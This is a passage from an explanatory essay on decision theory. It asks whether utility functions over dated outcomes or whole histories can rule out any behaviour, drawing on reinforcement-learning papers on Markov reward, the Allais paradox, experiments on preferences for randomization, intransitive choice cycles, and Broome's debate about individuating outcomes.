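It still can't fit her policy. If she went left on day 1, her choice on day 2 is between *u*₁(L) + *u*₂(L) and *u*₁(L) + *u*₂(R). She goes left again, and would pay ten cents to do it, so *u*₂(L) must be greater than *u*₂(R). If she went right on day 1, her choice is between *u*₁(R) + *u*₂(L) and *u*₁(R) + *u*₂(R). She goes right again, so *u*₂(R) must be greater than *u*₂(L), which contradicts the first case. The utility from day 1 can't resolve the contradiction because it is the same on both sides of each comparison and cancels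 out.

Adding the date of choice doesn't help either, because she makes the second choice on day 2 in both cases. The date was enough to fit Anna because she made one choice on each date. It would be enough for Eva too if we only had to fit the two walks she actually takes, since we could give L a utility of 1 and R a utility of 0 on both days. But we also have to fit what she would do on day 2 if she had taken R on day 1. A researcher could find that out by closing the left-hand path one morning and seeing which way she goes the next day.

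There are eight deterministic policies for two days and two paths, since there are two ways to start, two ways to continue after L and two ways to continue after R. A sum of dated utilities can strictly fit only the four in which the day 2 path doesn't depend on the day 1 path. In the other four, the person either repeats the day 1 path or switches.

We can also test a function of histories directly. With two days and two options, it is a sum of dated utilities exactly when

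*u*(L, L) + *u*(R, R) = *u*(L, R) + *u*(R, L),

because each side then contains every dated utility once. The 0–1 utilities in Eva's table give 1 on the left and 0 on the right. The day counts in the last column give 3 and 1. Neither function is a sum of dated utilities, so letting the outcome be a whole history really does add something to letting it carry a date.

Suppose instead that the state on day 2 includes the path she took on day 1. We can give her 1 for going left on day 1, 1 for taking the same path as yesterday on day 2, and 0 for anything else. The totals for the four histories are 2, 1, 0 and 1, which match the last column of the table. The function is again a sum over states, but the states now include some of the past.

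This move always works if the state can record enough. If the state on the last day contains the whole history, we can give every earlier day a utility of 0 and assign the utility of the whole history to the last day. Any function of histories can then be written as a sum of daily utilities. Additive separability therefore rules out behaviour only when the theorist has fixed what the state may contain. If the state contains only the calendar date, additive separability rules out Eva's behaviour. Adding yesterday's path to the state accommodates her, but not someone who always takes the path they have used more often so far, whose state would also need a running count.

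For many ordinary preferences, the value of an option today depends on what the person did before, because people get used to things, tire of them and like to finish what they started. The employees in Amsterdam who took snacks on the spot may have been influenced by what they had ordered a week earlier, which would be a weaker form of the same effect.

### What a sum of rewards can express

Computer scientists ran into Eva's problem in reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns to choose actions that earn numerical rewards. They usually describe its task as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, the actions possible in each state, the probabilities of moving to each next state, and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that the current state and action determine both the probabilities and the reward, so the past matters only if it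 affects the current state. The program maximises the expected sum of its rewards, with each reward multiplied by the same discount factor for every step of delay, as in Strotz's condition for sticking to a plan.

*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) gives a counterexample to the common, long-held assumption that such sums can represent complicated human preferences. An agent walks along the side of a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths, and it can jump down a level but never climb back. Staying on the low path forever has a utility of 100, staying on the middle path 0, and staying on the high path 50. The paper also assigns utilities to four further routes. None of these utilities looks irrational, but no process with one state for each path and a fixed discount factor below 1 can reproduce them all. With a factor of 0.9, for instance, the utilities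 of the high path and the four further routes determine all the rewards. Those rewards give the low path a utility of −30 and the middle path −20, instead of 100 and 0, which reverses their order.

Pitis avoided this problem by letting the discount factor depend on the state and the action, and even exceed 1 at times, as long as there is discounting in the long run. He derived this form of utility from seven axioms. He also proved that exactly one process with a fixed discount factor gives the correct value for the agent's best policy. That process gives the wrong values for policies the agent doesn't follow. So a fixed discount factor can reproduce what an agent does and still misrepresent how it ranks the alternatives, just as the 0–1 function fitted Eva's walks but not everything she would do.

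Pitis cites a 2002 review of research on human behaviour by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, who concluded that the discounted-sum model has little empirical support. He doesn't count this against discounting as a standard for rational agents, because people often fall short of such standards, but it does count against discounting as a description of how people behave.

A different part of Pitis's paper applies to Eva. His axioms assume that an agent's preferences in a state don't depend on how it got there. When they do, he builds new states out of histories. Two histories belong to the same new state if they end in the same old state and the agent ranks all possible continuations in the same way after both. On the morning of day 2, Eva is at the same front door whichever path she took the day before. But after L she ranks L first, and after R she ranks R first, so the front door splits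 into two states. Her preferences in each new state no longer depend on how she got there. Pitis notes that the list of new states can be infinite even when the original list is finite.

Two years later, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), by Abel and colleagues, asked more generally which tasks a reward can express if it depends only on the given state. They considered three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of fixed-length sequences of states and actions. For each, there are tasks that no such reward captures. They also gave efficient algorithms that decide whether a task is expressible and, if it is, construct the reward. They left rewards that depend on history, among other questions, for later work.

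A wider state helps with some of these failures but not others. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) revisits the counterexamples, including one with two policies that both keep the agent in its first state forever and differ only in what the agent would do in a second state, which it never reaches. No reward can make one of these policies better than the other, and neither can a function of whole histories, since both policies produce the same histories. Pitis's axioms require a rational agent to be indifferent between such policies. Someone who insists on ranking them must care about what she would have done, and a theorist who wants to represent that preference has to include her dispositions in the outcome, along with what happens.

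These papers left open how much of the past the state has to contain. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, derives the answer from the preferences themselves for problems with a fixed last period. He gives a person's wealth and habits as examples of what the state might need to contain. Someone used to high consumption may get less out of a given amount tomorrow than someone who isn't.

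Haskell merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, the person is indifferent between them whenever the same plan follows both, and they remain equivalent after any step that extends both in the same way. He proves that, of all the states that add some memory to the physical one, the resulting state is the smallest that lets one evaluate plans step by step. Under further conditions, choosing the best action in each merged state gives a policy that is optimal for the full history. The merged state can be much smaller than the full history. Thirty days of Eva's walks have more than a billion possible histories, but if she always repeats the previous day's path, where she goes next depends only on the single letter for that path.

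With a small state, the utility function can also turn out to be wrong. If only yesterday's path matters to Eva, she must choose the same path on day 3 after going left and then right as after going right twice. If the state is her full history, those two pasts are different states, so her choices on day 3 can differ.

Haskell's result covers only people whose preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and who agree with their later selves about what to do once the later selves know what has happened. Ben fails the last condition, because he stops preferring the 12 units when day 10 comes. Remembering the past doesn't remove the conflict, because he evaluates the same plans differently on the two days. The 0–1 recipe still fits him, because it uses only the actions he takes. It gives a utility of 1 to the history in which he asks for the 12 units on day 0 and takes the 10 on day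 10, although on day 0 he thinks that history is worse than the one in which he waits.

### Is the construction circular?

The recipe can't assign any utilities until someone supplies the policy. Richard Kennaway, who argued with Tyler in the comments on *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, thought that this disqualified it. A real utility function, he objected, lets one work out the utilities of various actions and so predict which of them a person will perform, whereas Tyler's requires knowing which action she performed to work out the utilities. Kennaway later called it the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. He pointed out that the same method gives a rock a utility of 1 for lying still and 0 for leaping into the air.

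Tyler replied that Kennaway had misunderstood him. He was wrapping an existing model that produced actions from what a person sensed, not watching her and labelling her actions afterwards. A computable model can produce those actions before the person acts.

Kennaway's complaint applies to a function that only assigns a 1 to the chocolate Anna took on 8 October. But suppose a researcher builds the function from the rule that she orders fruit for later days and takes chocolate for the same afternoon. That function assigns a 1 to chocolate on the afternoon of 15 October before the day arrives, and Tyler is right that this isn't circular.

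Kennaway replied that the utilities are still redundant. The model picks an action, the wrapper labels it with a 1, and the wrapper then picks the action labelled 1. Leaving out the last two steps would produce the same behaviour. Tyler said that without those steps the system wouldn't be a utility maximiser, so his proof needed them. Both are right, because the steps are needed to prove that some utility maximiser acts as Anna does, but they don't help explain or predict what she does. Every prediction comes from the model inside the wrapper.

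Kennaway overstated his case when he denied that the result is a utility function at all. It assigns numbers to options, and the person chooses the option with the highest number, which is all that the weaker sense of "having a utility function" requires. Having only two values does not rule out the stronger sense either, because the values in between that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory requires come from gambles. A 70 per cent chance of a history with utility 1 and a 30 per cent chance of one with utility 0 has an expected utility of 0.7. Ranking gambles by expected utility satisfies all four axioms, but the recipe does not show whether Anna would rank them that way.

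Tyler claimed too much in the other direction. When Sotala asked him for a case in which the wrapping gave a benefit that the original model lacked, he answered that utility functions provide a common framework for comparing different kinds of agent, such as a human and a machine, and for applying general theorems to them. That may be true of utility functions found in other ways. But a wrapped function assigns 1 to whatever the model outputs and 0 to everything else, so comparing Anna's function with a machine's just means comparing what they do. Every agent has such a function, so a theorem about agents that have one is a theorem about all agents. This is why Dewey could find no behaviour characteristic of agents with utility functions of this kind.

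If the researcher's prediction fails on 15 October, perhaps because the caterer has started to charge for chocolate, both the original model and the wrapped one fail. Changing the 1s and 0s by hand would correct the wrapped model for that afternoon only. To predict the next afternoon, he has to add the price to the original model.

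## What hypothetical choices and gambles can still rule out

If outcomes include the date of choice and a person makes only one choice at a time, some utility function fits everything she does. But it may not fit what she would have chosen from other menus at the same moment, or how she chooses between gambles.

### Why actual choices never form a cycle

Suppose Anna takes a snack from the caterer's tray every working day for a year, and we label each snack with the day it was offered. Monday's apple and Tuesday's apple are then different options, and each belongs to exactly one menu.

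For her choices to form a cycle, she would have to take some option *a* when she could have had *b*, take *b* when she could have had something else, and so on until the chain came back to *a*. But *b* was only ever on one tray, and she took *a* from that tray, so she never takes *b* and the chain stops after one step. This holds for any number of days and trays of any size. The 1s and 0s that fitted her first two choices therefore work for the whole year.

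In *Human Action*, the economist Ludwig von Mises used the same fact differently, to answer the view that someone who chooses *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a* is acting irrationally. He argued that one person's acts never happen at the same time, so we may not combine the three choices into a single scale of values, however short the interval between them. The choices show only that her valuations changed. Mises regarded a scale of values as a tool that theorists construct from people's acts, with no existence apart from them, and he didn't infer that she has one large utility function that includes time. He also imagined someone who acts erratically just to prove him wrong, and replied that refuting him is still an aim. No sequence of acts could count against this position, because it depends only on the acts coming one after another.

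### Several menus at one moment

Now suppose the caterer warns Anna that one of the three snacks will run out before he reaches her desk. He doesn't know which, so he gives her a form to mark her choice from each pair that might remain. She picks apple over crisps, crisps over chocolate, and chocolate over apple. She would pay ten cents for each of these picks.

Adding the date, Anna's hunger or her past orders to the outcomes can't remove this cycle, because these are the same for all three answers. Adding the menu would remove it, and a theorist can easily do that by accident, because a state describes Anna's surroundings, which include the tray. Histories that record what she was offered also include the menu, which is why the 0–1 construction fits even people whose choices form a cycle.

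If utility doesn't depend on which options are on the menu, a utility function rules out a larger share of possible answers as the number of options grows. A form that asks someone to choose from each pair of three snacks has three questions and eight possible sets of answers. Six of these match a ranking and two form a cycle. With five snacks there are ten pairs and 1,024 possible sets of answers, but only 120 match a ranking, so no utility function fits the other 904.

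Mises could object that Anna writes her answers a few seconds apart, so each has its own date. We can get round this by treating the completed form as a single choice. Suppose each snack is equally likely to run out. Anna's form then gives her a one-in-three chance of each snack. If she instead filled in the form according to a ranking, she would have a two-in-three chance of her favourite and a one-in-three chance of her second favourite. That has a higher expected utility unless she likes all three equally, and her ten cents show that she doesn't. If the outcome is just the snack she gets, handing in this form is a single act that no expected utility maximiser would perform. (In the weaker sense of having a utility function she still has one, because we can give this form a higher number than the other seven.)

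Rohin Shah argued that even behaviour with no recognisable goal maximises some utility function. A critic later told him that it was seriously misleading to say that all behaviour maximises expected utility. The critic argued that the construction is trivial when the outcomes are histories of the universe, but works less well when we know everything a system would do in other circumstances, as we often can in practice. Shah agreed that expected utility is not vacuous if we know this counterfactual behaviour. But he was attacking an argument that assumes only that a future AI is intelligent, which doesn't tell us what the AI would do in other circumstances.

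Shah may have conceded too much. Eva's policy of repeating yesterday's path already covers what she would do after every possible past, and a utility function over histories still fits it. Counterfactual behaviour can contradict a utility function only if the same outcome is available in more than one situation, as the apple is on two lines of Anna's form. The critic's point about limited resources was stronger. Even a bacterium swimming in search of food has to use them efficiently, so a theorist who assumes that food has the same value however the bacterium gets it can make falsifiable predictions. Shah accepted this for particular systems, where it is often obvious what counts as a resource.

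### Allais's gambles

Maurice Allais's gambles test the independence axiom. In the usual version, a person chooses between A and B, and also between C and D. We can describe the gambles with a lottery that draws one of 100 numbered tickets and pays these prizes, in millions of dollars.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
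| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people choose A over B because A makes them rich for certain. They also choose D over C, because a 10 per cent chance is hardly worse than an 11 per cent chance and the prize is five times as large.

If someone maximises the expected utility of money, choosing A over B requires

*u*(1) > 0.01 *u*(0) + 0.10 *u*(5) + 0.89 *u*(1),

and subtracting 0.89 *u*(1) from both sides gives

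0.11 *u*(1) > 0.01 *u*(0) + 0.10 *u*(5).

Choosing D over C requires

0.90 *u*(0) + 0.10 *u*(5) > 0.11 *u*(1) + 0.89 *u*(0),

and subtracting 0.89 *u*(0) from both sides gives

0.01 *u*(0) + 0.10 *u*(5) > 0.11 *u*(1).

This is the reverse of what the first choice required, so no assignment of numbers fits both choices. The table shows that on the first eleven tickets, A pays the same as C and B the same as D. On the other 89, the two gambles in each choice pay the same as each other, so under independence those tickets can't affect the choice.

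Suppose instead that she chooses between A and B on Monday and between C and D on Tuesday, and that her taste for money may change overnight. We can set *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1 on both days. Monday's choice requires *u*(5) to be less than 1.1, and Tuesday's requires it to be more than 1.1. The two choices no longer contradict each other, because *u*(5) could be 1.05 on Monday and 1.2 on Tuesday.

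We could also remove the contradiction without using dates, by adding a dollar to every prize in the second choice. No amount of money would then occur in both choices, and a utility function could fit them both by jumping between $5,000,000 and $5,000,001. To prevent such a jump, we would have to assume not only that more money is better, but also that one dollar makes little difference to someone with five million. Most economists assume this without comment when they use smooth functions of money. To get a contradiction from choices on different days, we need a similar assumption, that five million dollars is worth about as much on Tuesday as on Monday.

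A researcher can test whether changing tastes are responsible by reversing the order of the questions. With the utilities above, the subject would choose C over D on Monday and B over A on Tuesday, the opposite of Allais's pattern. Someone drawn to certainty would choose A and D in either order. Asking both questions in one sitting also leaves less time for tastes to change. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked 80 students two kinds of Allais question at the end of a 45-minute session. Twenty-five per cent violated expected utility on at least one, a proportion in line with similar experiments. A dated utility function would have to change within minutes to fit these students' choices.

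The computer scientist Bill Hibbard describes outcomes in a way that removes the contradiction even if she makes both choices at the same instant. The agents in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) have utility functions over their whole record of actions and observations. Two different actions can't lead to the same record, because the record includes the action. "Take A and receive a million" and "take B and receive a million" are therefore different outcomes, and the terms with 0.89 no longer cancel.

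The independence axiom concerns gambles that share an outcome, and the gambles these agents choose between never share one. Hibbard concludes that such an agent can still decide what to do if it breaks the axiom, whereas incomplete or cyclical preferences might prevent it from deciding. He adds that an agent that breaks independence or continuity may change its decisions in unintuitive ways as its probabilities change.

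Those changes are behaviour that expected utility can still rule out. Suppose Ben can have a million dollars for certain or gamble on getting five million or nothing, and we vary the chance of winning, *p*. Even if the outcome records which option he took, the expected utility of gambling is

*p* × *u*(gamble, 5) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(gamble, 0).

The gamble's expected utility is a straight line in *p*, and the certain million has a fixed utility, so the line can cross that level at most once. If Ben prefers to gamble at 20 per cent and at 60 per cent but prefers the certain million at 40 per cent, no expected utility function fits him unless the outcome also records the odds.

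### Paying for a coin toss

When tastes can vary from moment to moment, expected utility rules out no choices between certain outcomes made one at a time. It still rules out some choices between gambles, though Allais's example might suggest otherwise, and a single choice can show why.

Someone may be offered a choice between *x*, *y*, and a coin toss that gives her one or the other. As with Eva's two paths, the expected utility of the toss is an average of the utilities of *x* and *y*, so it can't exceed the higher of the two, even if the coin is biased. If she strictly prefers the toss to both *x* and *y*, she is therefore not maximising expected utility, whatever her tastes at that moment. Adding the date to the state doesn't change this, because she makes only one choice. To argue that she is maximising expected utility, one would have to treat *x* from a coin toss as a different outcome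 from *x* chosen directly, as it is in Hibbard's records.

Agranov and Ortoleva looked for people with this preference among 80 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. The students chose between pairs of lotteries that paid in tokens worth five cents each. In three of the ten questions, one lottery was better in every respect, such as 103 tokens for certain rather than 98. In another three, one was clearly better, but not in every respect. The other four were hard. One was a choice between a lottery with a 3/4 chance of 38 tokens and a 1/4 chance of 77, and a lottery with an even chance of 16 or 94.

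In the first part of the experiment, each question came up four times, far apart and without warning. One of those times, the students could also have the computer toss a coin for them, at a cost of one token. Later they answered seven of the questions three times in a row, knowing from the instructions that the questions would repeat. At the end, the computer picked one round at random from the two parts and paid them for it, so nobody could build a portfolio by choosing each lottery some of the time.

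Twenty-nine per cent of students chose the coin at least once, mostly on hard questions. On those questions 24 per cent chose it, compared with 8 per cent on the clear ones and 4 per cent on the ones where one lottery was better in every way. Because tossing the coin cost a token, these students weren't just breaking a tie. If more money is always better, no expected utility function of money and date fits their choice. (Without that condition, one could suppose that the students preferred having one token fewer.) Some may have chosen the coin by mistake, but careless clicking would not explain why students chose it more often on the hard questions.

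The repeated questions need more interpretation. When the repetitions were far apart, 90 per cent of students changed their answer to a question at least once, and 71 per cent did even when the repetitions came in a row. Almost all of these changes were again on the hard questions. Since only one round counted, answering *x*, *x*, *y* amounts to a gamble with a 2/3 chance of *x* and a 1/3 chance of *y*. Expected utility allows this only if the student values *x* and *y* equally.

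Evidence from Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment makes it unlikely that students' tastes changed between one screen and the next when they knew that the question was the same. Agranov and Ortoleva accept that their data don't exclude such rapid changes, so a defender of dated utilities can still appeal to them. Students took a median of seven seconds to answer a hard question the first time and two seconds for each repetition, about as long as it takes to move the mouse. They seem to have decided on a mixture of answers and then carried it out. Of the 52 students whose answers varied in this part and whose explanations two assistants classified in the same way, 41 said they had varied their answers deliberately, often to hedge their bets, and only one said that the lotteries seemed equally good.

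In a follow-up experiment with dated payments, students at the University of California, Irvine, chose between $12 today plus $10 in two weeks and $3 today plus $22 in two weeks. They answered three times in a row, knowing that the question would repeat, and 16 out of 47 changed their answer. This complicates studies like Halevy's, which compare a person's answers several weeks apart. Some people change their answer when almost no time has passed, so a change after four weeks may not be caused by the date.

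Hedging could make sense for someone who judges each gamble in more than one way. Agranov and Ortoleva describe a theory in which a person has several utility functions, works out a gamble's cash value under each, and goes by the lowest. Suppose *x* is worth $10 under one function and $4 under the other, and *y* is worth $4 and $10. Both have a lowest value of $4. A coin toss between them is worth between $4 and $10 under either function, so its lowest value is above $4, and she prefers it. The theory also predicts Allais's pattern, because her pessimism lowers the value she puts on uncertain gambles but not on certain sums. In the experiment, students who gave different answers to the same question asked several times in a row were somewhat more likely to violate expected utility on the Allais questions, with a correlation of 0.22.

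*Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) describes similar findings by other researchers. Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker found that 53 per cent of participants let a coin decide when doing so was free, although indifferent people might do that too. They also studied applicants to German universities, who had to submit several rankings of universities at the same time. A random draw determined which ranking counted, and 14 per cent of applicants submitted rankings that contradicted each other without any strategic reason. Like the evidence from the paid coin, this evidence doesn't depend on assuming that an option stays the same from one date to another.

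*Beyond Noise*, a recent replication by Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), again finds that people vary their answers, but disputes that difficulty explains the variation. It links the variation to conflicts between prominent features of the lotteries, such as the chances of the best and worst results. The preference for tossing a coin may also depend on whether the stakes are gains or losses. Agranov and Ortoleva mention early results in which people who liked randomising between gains disliked randomising between losses.

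### Apparent cycles in repeated choices

Psychologists have looked for cycles like the one on Anna's form since Amos Tversky's 1969 experiment. He offered each participant every pair from a set of five gambles twenty times, with other questions in between. People often gave different answers to the same pair, so he counted one gamble as preferred to another if the participant chose it more than half the time. By this definition, some participants had cyclical preferences.

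Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, use the example of a doctoral adviser to show why this definition can mislead. She meets her student Jim three times a week, and each time he offers her two of three places, the alumni center (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C). Over the year she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. She chooses whichever place is closer to where she has been teaching.

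| Day | Nearest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A | B | C |
| Wednesday | B | C | A |
| Friday | C | A | B |

She has an ordinary ranking each day, and the cycle appears only when Jim combines her choices from different days. A utility function of the place and her location fits all her choices. If Jim didn't know her location, he might think her preferences were cyclical.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test for something else. They suppose that a person moves between mental states, as the adviser moves between classrooms, and has a complete and transitive ranking in each. Let *P*(*x*, *y*) be the probability that she chooses *x* over *y*. Whenever she ranks *x* above *y* and *y* above *z*, she also ranks *x* above *z*, so *P*(*x*, *z*) must be at least as large as the probability of having the first two rankings together. That probability is at least *P*(*x*, *y*)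 + *P*(*y*, *z*) − 1. It follows that

*P*(*x*, *y*) + *P*(*y*, *z*) − *P*(*x*, *z*) ≤ 1.

Jim's adviser just satisfies this condition, with 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Her colleague, who advises a student called Bob, chooses A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent and A over C 70 per cent. Tversky's definition gives him the ranking A, B, C, but no mixture of rankings produces his choices, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is more than 1. For a mixture to fit his other two choice rates, he would have to choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time.

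Regenwetter and colleagues applied this condition to Tversky's data and data from other experiments on people and animals. Violations were about as rare as they would be by chance if everyone had transitive rankings, even though some of the experiments were designed to provoke cycles.

The two tests make different assumptions about what stays the same. Tversky could read a cycle in majority choices as a cycle in preferences only by assuming that a gamble has the same value to a participant on all twenty occasions, apart from random error. Regenwetter and colleagues let its value change from one occasion to the next, but they assume that the probability of each mental state is the same whichever pair is on offer. Without this assumption, Bob's adviser could still be choosing the nearest place each time if he was near C more often when Bob offered him A or C than when Bob offered other pairs.

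In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (2024), Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani use response times to argue that some cycles reflect real preferences rather than noise. People usually decide more slowly when they are close to indifferent, which is also when chance can most easily change their choice. If cycles came from noise, most should therefore contain at least one slow decision. The researchers reanalysed two earlier experiments with repeated choices between lotteries, counting a decision as fast if the participant's average time for it was below her median. In the first experiment, participants' majority choices formed a cycle in about 21 per cent of the cases where one was possible, and 54 per cent of those cycles consisted only of fast decisions. In the second, the figures were 15 and 90 per cent.

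Their main analysis uses a stricter criterion, which they say no combination of transitive preferences and noise can meet, even if the preferences vary at random. They still find a substantial number of cycles. Typically, a participant accepts a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning several times in a row, then accepts a much worse chance for a much larger prize, which takes her back to the gamble she started with.

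If response times track strength of preference, these cycles are hard to dismiss as carelessness. But even this method combines a person's answers to the same question from different occasions to infer which gamble she prefers. An analyst who assigns separate utilities to each trial can still fit all her answers, but can't use the first twenty to predict the twenty-first.

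## When two outcomes count as different

Even if labelling every trial separately predicts nothing, a particular label may be legitimate, because two trials can differ in a way that matters. Philosophers have debated when two outcomes count as different mainly using cases where a person's choice seems to depend on what else was on offer, but their answers also apply to dates.

### Maurice and the mountains

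John Broome's example is Maurice, who can go to Rome, go mountaineering or stay at home. Between home and Rome he stays at home, because visiting cities bores him. Between Rome and mountaineering he picks Rome, because mountains frighten him. But between mountaineering and home he goes mountaineering, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home. Going to Rome instead of mountaineering seems cultured to him, not cowardly. His choices therefore form a cycle.

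Maurice's reasons make sense, and the cycle disappears if we count staying at home as two outcomes. Staying at home after turning down Rome is restful, and we can give it a utility of 4. Rome gets 3 and mountaineering 2. Staying at home after turning down the mountains is cowardly and gets 1. These numbers fit all three choices.

The same method works for people whose reasons make less sense. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, describes an investor called Herb who wants only the highest return on his money. Herb picks Fiat shares over Renault, Renault over Volkswagen, and Volkswagen over Fiat. He hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen but likes it when the alternative is Renault. If "Fiat rather than Volkswagen" and "Fiat rather than Renault" are different outcomes, Herb's cycle disappears as well. We could remove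 anyone's cycle by labelling each option with whatever the person turned down to get it.

### Broome's dilemma

Broome used the example of Maurice against a view that goes back to David Hume. Humeans hold that no preference is irrational in itself, not even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome distinguishes extreme Humeans, who stop there, from moderate ones, who add that some combinations of preferences are irrational. Moderate Humeans usually use the axioms of decision theory, such as transitivity, to identify these combinations. Broome argues that no Humean can stay moderate. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out the argument in seven steps, roughly as follows.

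1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. Maurice seems rational, yet his preferences among home, Rome and mountaineering form a cycle.
3. The cycle disappears if staying at home counts as two outcomes, so Maurice can be rational without breaking the rule in step 1.
4. If we may always split outcomes like this, the rule forbids nothing.
5. To prevent that, we must either refuse to split some outcomes, or split them and require people to be indifferent between the parts.
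6. Both restrictions imply that some preferences are irrational in themselves, which a Humean denies.
7. A moderate Humean must therefore become an extreme one or give up being a Humean.

Broome rejects Humeanism. Under his principle of individuation, two outcomes count as different exactly when they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a *justifier*. If staying at home after turning down the mountains is cowardly, the cowardice makes that outcome worse and is therefore a justifier, so Maurice may treat it as a different outcome from staying at home without having turned them down.

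The other restriction in step 5 has the same effect. Suppose an apple is the same whether Anna picks it on a Monday or a Tuesday. We can count one outcome, or count two and require her to give them equal numbers. Either way, the day can't explain why she chose the apple once and the chocolate the next time.

Allowing one distinction is much less permissive than allowing all of them. The difference doesn't show with three destinations, because splitting home in two is enough to fit all eight sets of answers that Maurice could give. If we add a fourth destination, the seaside, which nobody needs courage to visit, there are six pairs and 64 possible sets of answers.

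| What the outcome includes | Sets of answers that some utility function fits |
|---|---|
| The destination | 24 |
| The destination, and whether he stayed at home rather than go mountaineering | 36 |
| The destination, and whatever he turned down | 64 |

Staying at home is cowardly in only one of the six choices, so Maurice can answer that one either way. His other five answers still have to match a ranking of the four destinations, and only 18 of their 32 possible combinations do. So a utility function that counts cowardly staying at home as a separate outcome still rules out 28 of the 64 possible sets of answers.

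It is harder to decide what counts as a justifier. In a variation by Filipović, Maurice knows that he would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and that he would feel silly doing so after turning down a chance to visit real ones. Filipović thinks we can't tell whether feeling silly makes staying at home a worse outcome without first deciding whether it is rational for Maurice to care about the feeling. Broome's principle was supposed to help us decide that. If feeling silly counts as a justifier, it is unclear why Herb's hatred of buying a Fiat rather than a Volkswagen does not. If feeling silly doesn't count, Maurice can ask why he should reject an option he values more.

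A Humean can criticise Herb more than this suggests. Besides consistency, *Can a Humean be moderate?* lists a means-end constraint that moderate Humeans accept. If Herb doesn't care which shares he owns except for the return, he should prefer the shares whose return he expects to be higher. The return on Fiat shares doesn't depend on what else he could have bought, so he is either wrong about the returns or not doing what would get him the highest one. A Humean can criticise him for either. In Filipović's second version of the case, Herb falsely believes that Italian shares will do worse when the alternative is German, because of what happened in the Second World War. Herb avoids a Humean's criticism only if he dislikes, for its own sake, owning Fiat after turning down Volkswagen, in which case he doesn't care only about money.

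### Asking the person

Labelling options by date causes the same problem as labelling them by menu. If Maurice made his three choices on three different weekends and we could always label the options by weekend, his choices would form no cycle, even if he had never thought about cowardice. Anna's year of snacks could not contain a cycle for the same reason.

In *Rational preference* (1996), James Dreier hopes to show that decision theory can serve as a theory of practical rationality, and thinks that Humeans need it to. He looks for the missing constraint in preferences that nobody can act on. With the utilities above, Maurice must prefer staying at home after turning down Rome (4) to mountaineering (2). He can never face this choice, because if mountaineering is available and he stays at home, he has turned down the mountains, not Rome. But he can imagine staying at home without being a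 coward and ask whether he would prefer that to mountaineering. If he wouldn't, his preferences are intransitive after all.

Dreier would ask Maurice whether his reason for preferring mountaineering to staying at home is that he cares about how the two options are related. Dreier concludes that Maurice is irrational if he hadn't noticed that his preferences form a cycle, or if he had noticed but didn't care about that relation.

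Mamou tests this with two other travellers. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to staying at home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers staying at home to Rome, because going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Her choices seem as reasonable as Maurice's, yet she doesn't share the preference that made his choices count as rational, because she would rather ski than stay at home even after turning down Rome. Alanis is like Mauricette, except that she enjoys the relief of having avoided homesickness in Rome even more than she enjoys skiing. She shares Maurice's preference, but it doesn't explain why her choices form a cycle.

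Dreier could reply that these women should think about Rome, since that is the option that changes for them. Mamou considers this reply and objects that people would have to check every preference of this kind, and there would be many. When three destinations are offered in pairs, each destination splits into two outcomes. That makes six outcomes and fifteen comparisons, of which Maurice can face only three. With five snacks there are 190 comparisons, of which Anna can face ten. But people needn't check each comparison if they know what matters to them. If Maurice knows that he minds cowardice and nothing else about the menu, he can settle all the comparisons from that.

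The method depends on honest answers. Suppose Maurice would rather go mountaineering than stay at home whatever he had turned down, and invents the story about cowardice to seem consistent. The story doesn't make him rational by Dreier's standard, which concerns what he cares about. We can't expose him by offering him the imaginary choice, but we could watch how he reacts if a storm closes the mountains before anyone invites him. He should be relieved if he was telling the truth, because he can stay at home without being a coward, and disappointed if he was lying. We could also see whether he would pay his friends not to invite him, though a refusal wouldn't prove much, since he might think that paying was cowardly too.

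Some people don't know what distinctions they draw. The employees in Amsterdam ordered more unhealthy snacks when they were hungry, but few would have said, if asked, that they wanted crisps next Thursday because they were hungry today. By Dreier's test, hunger at the time of ordering is therefore not part of the outcome, and a theorist should leave it out when judging whether these people are consistent. It still helps predict what they order, so a forecast of the caterer's sales should include it.

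### Politeness and the menu

Mamou retells a similar example that the economist Amartya Sen gave in 1993. A friend invites you to dinner and lets you choose one of two pieces of fruit, and she gets the other. You choose a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But between the big apple and the small one, you politely take the small one. No utility function that depends only on which fruit you eat can fit all three choices.

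Including what your friend gets in the outcome would solve this, but it would also make any set of choices fit, even those of a guest who picks at random. Taking the big apple and leaving her an orange would be a different outcome from taking it and leaving her a small apple. Since she always gets the fruit you didn't take, you could work out the menu from the outcome, so no two menus would have an outcome in common. It would be better to record only whether you took the bigger of two apples. If the host also had pears and plums, that description would still rule out cycles in which politeness plays no part.

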